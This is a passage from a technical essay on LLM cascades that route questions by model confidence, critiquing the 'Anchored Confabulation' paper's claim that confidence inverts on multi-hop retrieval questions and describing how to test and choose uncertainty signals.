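Calibration matters more when a router compares the confidence of two models, because rescaling each model's scores changes the difference between them. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that calibrating both models made routing steadier and improved the trade-off between accuracy and use of the small model on several datasets. But getting the large model's confidence for this comparison normally means running that model on every question, which the cascade was meant to avoid.

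### What a stricter threshold buys

The remaining adjustment is to raise τ. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a cascade that judges which of two answers is better. The first stage is JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities but no text, and the fallback is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hardest of their 1,500-pair test sets paired a good answer with a worse one written more elaborately, which often misled JEV.

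| τ | Pairs kept | Wrong among those kept | Share escalated | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 720 | 57 (7.9%) | 52% | 89.1% |
| 0.95 | 569 | 31 (5.4%) | 62% | about 89.7% |
| 0.99 | 354 | 5 (1.4%) | 76% | 90.1% |

Raising τ from 0.90 to 0.99 brought accuracy to 90.1%, the same as GPT-6 Astra alone, but JEV then decided less than a quarter of the pairs.

The stricter threshold escalated 366 more pairs but raised final accuracy by only one point, or about 15 pairs. JEV had got 52 of the 366 wrong, so GPT-6 Astra got about 37 of the same 366 wrong.

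Raising τ worked at all because few of JEV's errors had the very highest confidence. If a score is inverted, the answers most likely to be wrong have the highest confidence, so the operator has to escalate nearly everything else before a rising threshold reaches them.

Sometimes no confidence threshold helps. In another test, JEV had to decide whether a free-text response contained false claims, with no reference text to check it against. It was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91, and the AUC of its confidence was 0.498. GPT-5.4 was right 56.0% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.96. The task is quite different from multi-hop question answering, but in both, the model lacks the text it needs and its confidence doesn't fall.

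More escalation can lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a three-model cascade in which accuracy on three types of hallucination peaked when the system escalated 20–30% of cases and fell at higher rates. On a fourth type, every escalation rate tested gave lower accuracy than no escalation. The first model was the strongest of the three, so escalation sent doubtful cases to weaker models.

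### When confidence is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the chances that the first and second models are right on question *x*, and let *c* be the cost of escalating, measured in errors. Keeping the first answer has an expected cost of $1-\eta_1(x)$. Escalating has an expected cost of $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. The best rule is therefore to escalate when

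$$
\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c .
$$

A confidence threshold does not use $\eta_2$. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, it can still match the best rule at every budget if $\eta_1$ and $\eta_1-\eta_2$ rank the questions in the same order. The simplest case is when the second model is equally reliable on every question.

That result assumes the system knows $\eta_1$, but a real system has only a confidence score. Low-confidence routing therefore works only if the score ranks answers by their real chance of being right and escalation most improves the answers least likely to be right. The thousand-question example meets the second condition by construction. If escalation repairs half of the wrong answers, its gain is $(1-\eta_1)/2$, which is greatest where $\eta_1$ is lowest. Case B fails only because the confidence score is a poor proxy for $\eta_1$.

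Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three settings in which the rule breaks down, all with image classifiers.

The first model covered all the ImageNet categories, while the second was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in the training set but only 2% or 4% of the other images. The confidence rule sent the specialist pictures of all kinds, many of which the first model was better at classifying. A retrieval system runs the same risk if it escalates every low-confidence question to a specialized source, such as an index of legal documents.

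The researchers randomly labeled all the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so both models could only guess on those categories. The first model's confidence was low, so the rule escalated these images without any benefit. Questions with no clear answer, such as the one about the castrated grand vizier, could waste escalations in the same way.

In this case, the training set had few examples of some categories, while the test set had the same number from every category. The larger model handled the rare categories better, but the first model's confidence was a poor guide to when the larger model was needed. A team that tunes its threshold on single-hop questions and then receives multi-hop ones may have a similar problem.

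A change in the data can also lower both a cascade's accuracy and its escalation rate, so someone monitoring only the escalation rate might think the inputs were getting easier. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) gradually degraded images with blur, noise and simulated weather while holding the threshold at 0.7. On a ten-category task, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, while the escalation rate fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%.

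As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict the gain from escalating, using only the first model's output. It beat the confidence rule in all three settings. It helps little when that output doesn't help predict the second model's errors, and one version badly overfitted its training data. A confident error caused by a missing bridge could be hard for such a network to catch if the first model's probabilities look the same as they do for a right answer.

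*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) still cites specialised fallbacks and changes in the data as reasons why simple confidence rules fail. But in Bouchard's tests on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and code, the better of two scores trained to predict the gain from escalating was at most 0.7 points ahead of the best plain score based on word probabilities, and it was slightly behind on two benchmarks. With general-purpose models and ordinary questions, a plain confidence score seems to achieve most of the available benefit.

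### Where the rule works well

Bouchard's two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. The AUC of their confidence scores was only 0.63 to 0.80, so a fairly weak signal can still be useful. Moslem and Kelleher cite an experiment in which small models matched large ones on the 20% of questions where they were most confident, which is a good argument for a strict threshold for the right kind of question.

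One of the clearest successes of low-confidence escalation is in education. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used 2,100 decisions from Khan Academy about whether a student had shown understanding of a point in a mathematics conversation, each rated by three experts. A small model made each decision and stated its confidence, and a larger model from the same company took over if the confidence was too low. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts by kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement.

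| Small → large model | AUC of confidence | Share escalated | Kappa: small, cascade, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783, 0.802, 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677, 0.763, 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740, 0.783, 0.810 |

The Claude cascade cost 76% less than using Opus for everything and cut the median response time by 61%. It closed only about half of the small gap between Haiku and Opus, although the remaining difference was within sampling error. The Gemini cascade stayed clearly behind its large model. Flash-Lite gave only three confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, so a threshold could barely separate the answers to escalate from those to keep.

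Burleigh says a cascade is worth using only if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the large model is clearly better on the escalated cases, and the small model handles enough of the rest to save money. The Claude pair met all three conditions. On the 7% of decisions Haiku escalated, its kappa was 0.211, compared with 0.471 for Opus.

JEV also did well on comparisons more ordinary than the hard pairs. With τ fixed at 0.9 in advance, the cascade escalated 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of Astra's fee. In the thousand-question example, the rule catches only 52% of the errors.

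Both tasks suit the rule much better than multi-hop retrieval does. The small model was given the whole conversation or both answers, so no search could miss necessary information. It was also right about 90% of the time, compared with 40% in the example, so there were few wrong answers to keep.

A good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. JEV's confidence had an AUC of 0.88 on one of Li, Miao and colleagues' benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested JEV on seven sets of graded items and found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.70 on six and 0.49, no better than chance, on the seventh.

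The same can happen within a task. The AUC of Haiku's confidence was 0.876 on the 90% of Burleigh's decisions where all three experts agreed, but 0.620 on the 213 where they split two to one. The calibration error rose from 0.051 to 0.209. Some of the drop in AUC must come from the labels, since a two-to-one vote is less reliable than a unanimous one. But because the split decisions were only a tenth of the total, the overall AUC was still 0.857.

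## Testing whether confidence runs backwards on multi-hop questions

In Case B of the thousand-question example, low-confidence routing did worse than random escalation because the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In *Anchored Confabulation*, Lathkar claims that this happens on some multi-hop questions and advises routers to escalate confident answers to those questions. The evidence isn't yet strong enough to justify rebuilding a router, because the main result shrank to near chance on fresh questions and the experiments measure whether a question would gain from escalation, not whether its answer is wrong.

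### What PHC measures

Lathkar ran two systems on every question, a first pass and a graph system. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, wrote the answers in both. The first pass read the five passages that an embedding search ranked highest. The graph system could also use about 15,000 facts per benchmark, which a language model had extracted from the documents. It started from the names in the question and followed links between facts for up to two steps.

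A question counts as needing escalation if the graph system's answer has the higher F1:

$$
G^* = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F_1(\text{graph}) > F_1(\text{first pass}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

PHC ("parametric hallucination confidence") is the AUC of first-pass answer confidence as a predictor of $G^*$. The positives are the questions that need escalation, so a PHC above 0.5 indicates an inversion, where questions answered with higher confidence tend to need escalation more.

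Lathkar takes a PHC above 0.5 to mean that the model is "more confident when its answer is wrong". That doesn't follow, because $G^*$ is 0 both when the first pass is right and when the two systems fail equally badly. Here are 100 invented questions:

| Questions | Confidence | First pass | Graph system | Needs escalation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 0.9 | right | right | no |
| 50 middling | 0.6 | wrong | right | yes |
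| 40 hard | 0.3 | wrong | wrong | no |

Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so confidence predicts correctness perfectly. But the model is more confident on each middling question than on 40 of the 50 questions that don't need escalation, so PHC is 0.8. If a better graph system could also answer the 40 hard questions, PHC would drop to 0 with no change in the model's confidence.

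PHC is still useful to a router, which should skip questions that escalation can't help. But PHC describes a pair of systems, so it can't show by itself that the first model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answers are correct.

Lathkar's MuSiQue data probably look a good deal like the example. The first pass matched the reference answer exactly on only 1.2% of 500 questions, or six of them, and its average F1 was 0.083. About 198 of the 500 did not need escalation, so nearly all of those must be questions on which the first pass fell short and the graph system did no better. (Exact match is harsh on answers written as full sentences, so a few more may have been right in substance.)

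### The three-hop result

The confidence score was the text-based one that penalises hedging and rewards names and numbers. Those two features made up 55% of the weight. The other three were unusual length, how many of the question's entities the answer mentioned, and phrases that signal difficulty, such as "I cannot determine".

| Questions | Number | PHC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, single-hop | 500 | 0.526 |
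| HotpotQA, bridge | 406 | 0.448 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, bridge | 255 | 0.455 |
| MuSiQue, two hops | 264 | 0.528 |
| MuSiQue, three hops | 160 | 0.702 |
| MuSiQue, four hops | 76 | 0.634 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 94 | 0.686 |

Only the AUCs in the last three rows were significantly above 0.5. The usual formula for the error of an AUC gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.62 to 0.78 at three hops and 0.51 to 0.76 at four.

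Lathkar argues that fabrication is most likely on three-hop questions. With two hops, the passages often cover the whole chain. With three, they cover only the ends, and the model has learned enough related facts in training to make up a plausible middle. With four, its answers start to hedge. On comparison questions, the passages describe both things without indicating which is older or larger, so the model answers from what it learned in training.

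Confidence was above 0.6 on 48% of wrong answers to three-hop questions, compared with 33% at two hops and 30% at four. The thousand-question example used this 48% figure. Escalating only low-confidence answers, with a cut-off of 0.6, would miss nearly half of the three-hop errors, which is a serious problem whether or not the signal is inverted. Showing an inversion would also require the share of right answers with confidence above 0.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was above 0.6 on 86% of its wrong answers, and its PHC was only 0.582.

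Sorting all 500 MuSiQue questions into fifths by confidence gives the clearest view of the result:

| Confidence | MuSiQue questions that needed escalation | Natural Questions that needed escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 48% | 59% |
| Second | 50% | 50% |
| Third | 65% | 60% |
| Fourth | 68% | 60% |
| Highest fifth | 71% | 62% |

A rule that escalated only the least confident MuSiQue answers would pick the questions least likely to benefit. The 23-point gap between the most and least confident fifths is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, almost half of the least confident answers also needed escalation, and a rule that escalated only the most confident answers would miss them.

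### Supplying the missing facts

Lathkar tested whether missing facts cause the inversion by adding those facts to the prompt. MuSiQue lists the sub-questions behind each question along with their answers, so Lathkar could add the true answers one at a time. The labels came from the original run, which had no added facts. The main series used a simpler confidence score, based only on hedging and named entities, and a later check applied the five-feature score to the same answers.

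| Model and set-up | No facts | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, simple score | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Sonnet, five-feature score | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |
| Haiku, simple score | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.626 | 0.533 |
| Haiku, five-feature score | 0.614 | 0.662 | 0.565 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple score | 0.616 | 0.591 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Sonnet without passages, simple score | 0.594 | 0.534 | 0.522 | 0.541 |

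In the top row, PHC falls to chance with three facts, and Lathkar concludes that missing facts must be the cause. PHC rises with one fact, a result that gives the paper its title. Lathkar concludes that this happens because a single confirmed step "anchors" the model and commits it to finishing the chain from memory.

The rise is 0.043, and each of the two values has a standard error of about 0.04. Lathkar tested each value against 0.5 but did not test them against each other. The rise also depends on the measure. For Sonnet it becomes a fall under the five-feature score, and for Haiku it appears only under that score. One fact raised PHC in two of the six rows.

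The fall with three facts is more consistent, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In MuSiQue, the answer to the last sub-question is also the answer to the whole question, so with three facts the prompt contained the final answer. The labels still recorded which questions had originally needed escalation. Confidence in an answer copied from the prompt shouldn't predict those labels well, whatever caused the original errors.

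A fairer test is to supply every bridge fact and hold back the final answer. Lathkar also ran the experiment at two and four hops, so the figures for it exist:

| Hops | Questions | Standard error near 0.5 | No facts | All bridge facts | Final answer too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 264 | 0.04 | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.587 |
| Three | 160 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| Four | 76 | 0.07 | 0.672 | 0.486 | 0.533 |

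Supplying all the bridge facts made almost no difference to the inversion at two and three hops, though it should have removed the inversion if missing facts were the cause. PHC dropped to chance at four hops, but that is the smallest sample. At two hops, PHC was still significantly above 0.5 when the prompt contained the final answer, so something besides missing facts must connect this confidence score to the labels. The connection may be answer type, since the score is higher for names and the graph system may do better on questions whose answer is a name.

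The runs without retrieval suggest another cause of the inversion, the confidence score itself. On 150 of the three-hop questions, PHC was 0.575 without passages and 0.702 with them. The passages lowered confidence by an average of 0.27 on questions that needed escalation and 0.34 on the others, which widened the gap between the two groups. Lathkar says that the model used more citation phrases when the passages contained the answer, but the five-feature score counts "based on the context" as a sign of struggle. If the model used that phrase because the passages contained the answer, the score was lower for well-supported answers, which would explain some of the inversion.

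### Fresh questions and a repeat run

Lathkar repeated the basic measurement on 200 three-hop questions from MuSiQue's training set and got 0.531, which is not significantly above chance. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected a true value of 0.70. The two results differ by 0.17, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

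The paper attributes the difference to the reference answers, which averaged 1.3 words in the new sample and 4.2 in the old one. With such short references, both systems often scored close to zero, which made the labels noisy. That may be right, but it would mean that PHC depends on the length of the reference answers, which is a drawback when testing a real system. Selection probably also contributed, since 0.702 was the highest of seven values, and the highest of several noisy values tends to shrink when measured again.

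There are also reasons to doubt the result on the original questions. The no-facts condition of the injection experiment was supposed to repeat the ordinary first pass, with the same model, questions and labels. Lathkar attributes its lower PHC of 0.613 to the simpler confidence score, but the five-feature score gave 0.616. Average confidence under the five-feature score also differed, at about 0.79 in this run and 0.58 in the original. So something else changed between the runs, and it removed almost half of the apparent inversion.

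The peak at three hops isn't stable either. Under the simple score, PHC with no added facts was lowest at three hops (0.613, compared with 0.682 at two and 0.672 at four). The paper is also inconsistent about the share of three-hop questions labelled as needing escalation, which is about 62% in most of the paper but 44% in the comparison with the fresh sample.

### A threshold law with one spike

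From the injection results, Lathkar proposes an "Anchoring Threshold Law". For a question with *n* hops, the number of facts that triggers the rise is

$$
k^*(n) = \lfloor n/3 \rfloor ,
$$

that is, *n*/3 rounded down. It predicts no rise at two hops, a rise after one fact at three hops, a weaker one after one fact at four, and a rise after two facts at six.

At four hops, PHC fell from 0.672 to 0.649. The main text nevertheless lists the weaker spike as confirmed, while an appendix describes the same result as flat. Nobody has tested six hops. The evidence for a law about chains of any length is therefore a single rise of about one standard error at three hops.

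If the law were true, it would matter for systems such as IRCoT, which search in steps. After the first step on a three-hop question, such a system has one fact and should be most prone to confident wrong answers. Lathkar tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on the same 160 questions. PHC was 0.575 before the first step and 0.557, 0.566 and 0.472 after the first, second and third steps, so the predicted rise did not appear.

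Lathkar suggests that GPT-4o is less prone to the effect than Sonnet, and cites IRCoT's slightly lower F1 with Sonnet (0.192 against 0.195) as a sign of trouble. The paper presents these as three-hop scores, but elsewhere it gives the same two numbers as averages over four benchmarks, one of which is single-hop. Even if they are three-hop scores, a gap of 0.003 is too small to show much.

### Stronger models, self-ratings and humility prompts

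The claim with the widest consequences is that this problem is worse in better models, so upgrading the model without changing the router lets a larger number of confident errors through.

| Model | Three-hop questions | PHC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.438 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 160 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 0.527 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 160 | 0.702 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 160 | 0.731 |

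The rows are ordered by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers. The rank correlation between rating and PHC is 0.9, and Lathkar reports a *p*-value of 0.037. That *p*-value relies on an approximation that works badly for five points. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and ten of those give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, so the exact two-sided *p*-value is 10/120, or about 0.08.

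The ordering of the three Claude models is cleaner because they shared a prompt and a search index. The step from Sonnet to Opus is smaller than its standard error, though, and most of the trend is the gap between Haiku and the other two. They also shared labels. For Haiku and Opus, PHC therefore measures how well their confidence predicts the questions on which *Sonnet* needed help. Llama gives an idea of how much this can matter. With labels from its own runs its PHC was 0.438, and with Sonnet's labels it was 0.616, which is on the other side of chance. (The lower figure comes from only 32 questions and a different set-up.)

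Borrowed labels also cast doubt on what would otherwise be the paper's most worrying result. Lathkar asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, a kind of signal many real systems use. The model's ratings had a PHC of 0.730 with no added facts and 0.684 with one, higher than the wording score in both cases.

But the labels again came from Sonnet, and GPT-4o was much better at these questions, averaging a first-pass F1 of 0.296 on MuSiQue against Sonnet's 0.083. GPT-4o may have correctly answered some questions that the graph system could answer and Sonnet's first pass could not. High confidence on those questions would be justified, but it would still push PHC above 0.5. The same problem affects a test in which GPT-4o answered each question three times. With one fact supplied, its answers agreed more on the questions labelled as needing escalation than on the others (0.772 against 0.688,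 where 1 is perfect agreement).

Lathkar also tried a "humility" prompt, which told the model how many facts it had and how many were missing, and instructed it to express real uncertainty about the missing ones. With one fact supplied, PHC was 0.538 with the prompt and 0.656 without it, and the paper concludes from this that the prompt works. However, the first figure is from GPT-4o and the second is from Sonnet. GPT-4o's PHC on three-hop questions was only 0.527 to begin with, so a prompt had little to reduce. With two facts, GPT-4o scored 0.600 with the humility prompt, slightly above Sonnet's 0.595 without it.

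### Tests that use right and wrong answers

Lathkar also ran tests without retrieval in which answers were labeled right or wrong, and found no significant inversion on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark or on 400 medical exam questions. On the medical questions, Haiku's confidence predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.518 for factual recall and 0.492 for questions that needed several steps. These results are weak evidence about retrieval systems because the tests had no search step that could miss information.

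*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) is more directly relevant. It tested confidence signals on 500 MuSiQue questions in each of five systems that alternate between reasoning and searching, all built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its AUCs measure how well the signals predict *right* answers, so a value below 0.5 would indicate an inversion.

- Asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUCs of 0.72 to 0.81.
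- Agreement among ten sampled answers gave 0.68 to 0.78.
- Four signals based on word probabilities were inverted in one of the five systems, ReAct, with AUCs of 0.32 to 0.42.

In ReAct, confidence really does run backwards relative to correctness. This isn't specific to multi-hop questions, because the same four signals scored 0.30 to 0.50 in ReAct on single-hop questions. The choice of signal and system mattered more than the number of hops.

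Results on HotpotQA are similar. *LProp* (2026) tests two Qwen models on 1,024 questions each. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, has AUCs of 0.75 and 0.83, and a new estimator has AUCs of 0.81 and 0.90. These are in line with published AUCs for factual questions in general, which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Even AUCs in this range are not very good. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

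Lathkar's way of reading confidence from wording is one of the weaker options. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which averaged results over five models, wording separated right from wrong answers less well on every dataset than word probabilities or agreement in meaning did.

True inversions do occur in individual models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) describes models deciding whether to keep or withdraw each of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 kept 18% of its answers, and only a quarter of those were right, while 99% of the answers it withdrew were right. Its AUC was 0.031. Reversing its decisions would give an AUC of 0.969, so it seems more likely that the model confused the two options than that it couldn't judge its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, kept nearly all its answers and had an AUC of 0.522.

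Older evidence counts against the idea that confidence becomes less informative as models become more capable. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found that on multiple-choice questions, confidence predicted correctness better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.83 or more. But those models are several generations old, and the multiple-choice format doesn't test what happens when the fact linking two hops is missing.

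Confidence read from an answer's wording therefore appears to be a poor guide to escalation on hard multi-hop questions, and a low-confidence rule that uses it can fail to escalate about half of the errors. It has not been shown that confidence generally runs backwards, or that the risk is greater at three hops or in stronger models. An operator who reversed the rule because of one benchmark could easily make a working router worse.

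### Running the test on your own system

The test takes little effort compared with the harm guessing can cause. It requires a sample of real questions, both answers to each, and someone to mark the answers.

1. **Run both stages on every question.** Take a random sample of traffic and escalate all of it, including the questions that the current rule would keep. Record the first-pass confidence from the same run as the answer that gets marked. If the model changes, collect new labels, since borrowed ones can flip the result.

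2. **Mark each answer as right or wrong, and keep two labels.** One is whether the first pass was wrong. The other is whether the question was recoverable, meaning that the first pass got it wrong and escalation improved the answer. Count the cases in which both stages fail, because they can produce a high PHC on their own. Word overlap is a risky basis for the labels. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) had to abandon it for one dataset and match answers by meaning instead. If partial credit is unavoidable, recompute the AUC with several cut-offs for "right", as *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) does with 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6.

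3. **Split the questions by number of hops before looking at any results.** Have a person count the hops on at least part of the sample. Keep comparison questions separate from bridge questions. With seven groups, the most extreme one will look interesting by chance, so treat it as a lead to check on new data.

4. **Compute two AUCs in each group.** One is the AUC of confidence as a predictor of right answers, and the other is its AUC as a predictor of recoverable questions. They have to be read together:

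| Predicting right answers | Predicting recoverable questions | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | below 0.5 | Low-confidence escalation picks useful questions. |
| above 0.5 | above 0.5 | The model detects its errors, but escalation can't fix the least confident ones. |
| below 0.5 | above 0.5 | Confidence really is inverted, and the confident errors can be fixed. |
| below 0.5 | below 0.5 | Confidence is inverted, but escalation doesn't fix the confident errors. |

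5. **Take enough questions.** With $n_1$ recoverable questions and $n_0$ others, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about

$$
\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} .
$$

An 80% chance of detecting a departure from 0.5 requires that departure to be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives the number of questions needed in each group:

| Share recoverable | To detect an AUC of 0.60 | To detect an AUC of 0.55 |
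|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 260 | about 1,050 |
| 20% | about 410 | about 1,630 |
| 10% | about 730 | about 2,900 |

Two hundred cases can be enough to measure a strong signal. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.851 from 200 cases, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.90. When the AUC is near 0.5, a sample of that size gives an interval of about 0.08 on either side, which is too wide to distinguish a mildly inverted signal from a useless one. Anyone checking Lathkar's result on MuSiQue can use a larger sample than the paper did. The development set has 1,252 two-hop, 760 three-hop and 405 four-hop questions, according to *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026).

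6. **Put an interval on every AUC and every difference.** Draw questions at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the old one, recompute the AUC, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This needs no further model calls. To compare two signals or two prompts on the same questions, compute both AUCs on each resample and take the interval of their difference. DeLong's test for paired AUCs does the same job with a formula.

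7. **Repeat the test on new questions before reversing anything.** Reverse the rule for a group only if the AUC for recoverable questions is above 0.5 in both samples, with intervals that exclude 0.5. If the interval includes 0.5, the sample hasn't settled the direction. An interval that is narrow as well, say 0.47 to 0.53, means that the signal is close to useless for that group and the system needs a different one.

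## Choosing a signal that responds to missing evidence

A signal can detect a missing bridge fact only if the fact's absence changes what the signal measures. In the constructed Luther example, no passage names the author of *Young Man Luther*, but the model still gives "Katharina von Bora" a high probability and would probably give the same answer if asked again. A signal computed from the answer alone is likely to miss this error. The passages, search scores and individual hops contain more information about the gap.

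### Token probability and stated confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to its own words. For an answer made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_N$ to a prompt *x*, it is

$$
P(r \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(r_n \mid r_1, \dots, r_{n-1}, x).
$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores because every factor is at most 1. The usual correction takes the *N*th root of the product, where *N* is the number of tokens, so a four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9 instead of 0.66. Computing the score needs no extra model call, though some commercial models don't return token probabilities.

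Token probability reveals uncertainty about the answer itself, such as when a model gives two names similar probabilities. It misses the Luther error because the model is no longer uncertain once it has chosen Luther as the author.

Asking a model to state its confidence takes a few more tokens if it writes a percentage next to its answer, or another call if the system asks afterwards whether the answer is right. More careful methods require much more computation. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sampled 20 answers per question from open models and asked the model five times to judge correctness. This was too expensive for commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers, with a probability for each.

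In all these versions, the model rates its answer using the same knowledge and passages it used to write the answer. A model that mistook Luther for the author therefore has no new evidence of the mistake. GPT-4o's self-ratings on three-hop questions, discussed above, may even have been higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A system can also sample several answers with some randomness and measure how much they agree. Counting identical strings is too strict, since "Katharina von Bora" and "Luther's wife, Katharina" are the same answer. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known as a way to detect hallucinations. A simple version works like this:

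1. Sample, say, ten answers to the question.
2. Use an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, to group the answers that imply each other.
3. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers in group *c* and compute

$$
H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .
$$

If the ten answers split five, three and two, *H* is 1.03. If nine are Katharina von Bora and one is Joan Erikson, *H* is 0.33, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the answer. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30.

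When a model has stored a falsehood, or the passages strongly suggest a wrong bridge, the same error recurs across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) finds that these self-consistent errors are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. All four detection methods it tests have clear trouble with them, including methods that don't use sampling. Adding a probe that draws on a second model improved detection, presumably because two models are less likely to share a falsehood.

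Lathkar tried to stop the model from repeating stored answers by telling it to use only the passages. With that instruction, the model may reply "cannot determine from passages" all three times, which also counts as perfect agreement. A system that samples answers should therefore treat a refusal as a reason to escalate, whatever the agreement score.

### Irrelevant passages lower measured uncertainty

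Adding passages to the prompt can lower uncertainty scores even if the passages are useless. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested seven such scores, based on token probabilities or on ten sampled answers, with two 7-billion-parameter models. On PopQA, a set of single-hop questions, an irrelevant passage significantly lowered every score in both models.

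Mistral shows the effect most clearly. One of the scores roughly counts how many different meanings the sampled answers have. It averaged 4.18 without passages and 1.08 with either a relevant or an irrelevant passage, so it could not distinguish useful evidence from useless text. Some of the agreement among the answers may have come from repeated refusals.

Soudani and colleagues also set out five conditions, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty ought to change when a system adds passages. They assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other. The last column gives the results for Llama 2 on PopQA:

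| Effect of the passages | Uncertainty should | Uncertainty did |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unchanged, passages support it | fall | fall |
| Answer unchanged, passages contradict it | rise | fall |
| Answer changes from wrong to right | fall | fall |
| Answer changes from right to wrong | rise | fall |
| Answer unchanged, passages irrelevant | stay level | stay level or rise slightly |

The last row helps explain the overall drop in uncertainty. If it didn't fall when the answer stayed the same, the drop must have come from questions where the irrelevant passage changed the answer.

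The fourth row is the most worrying for a router. When a keyword search turned a right answer into a wrong one, semantic entropy fell from 4.15 to 3.55 on average. With an embedding search, the score that counts meanings rose in only 21% to 39% of such cases, depending on the dataset. These tests used old models and single-hop questions, but a search that finds only Luther's relatives is much like one that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

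### Deciding whether to search at all

Uncertainty scores do better at an earlier decision, whether a question needs a search in the first place. Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods for making it, 27 of them uncertainty scores, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. The model first answered without passages, and the AUC measured how well a score predicted that this answer was right. The table gives the range for the five best-performing uncertainty scores:

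| | TriviaQA (single-hop) | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.71–0.74 | 0.59–0.67 |
| Searches per question | 0.22–0.30 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Right answers, never searching | 63.6% | 10.6% |
| Right answers, always searching | 61.0% | 10.0% |
| Right answers, searching when uncertain | 64.0–65.0% | 10.0–10.2% |
| Right answers with a perfect choice | 73.6% | 16.4% |

On TriviaQA, the scores avoided at least 70% of the searches, slightly raised accuracy, and used far less compute than most of the purpose-built systems in the comparison. On MuSiQue, they triggered a search for nearly every question, and the search didn't help. A better score could have raised accuracy there to 16.4% at most, because the model could search only once per question.

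One of the purpose-built systems, SeaKR, measures uncertainty from the model's internal activations. Its AUC was 0.78 on single-hop questions from TriviaQA but 0.37 on multi-hop questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it tended to assign lower uncertainty to wrong answers than to correct ones. A signal that works on single-hop questions may therefore fail on multi-hop ones.

### Asking whether the passages suffice

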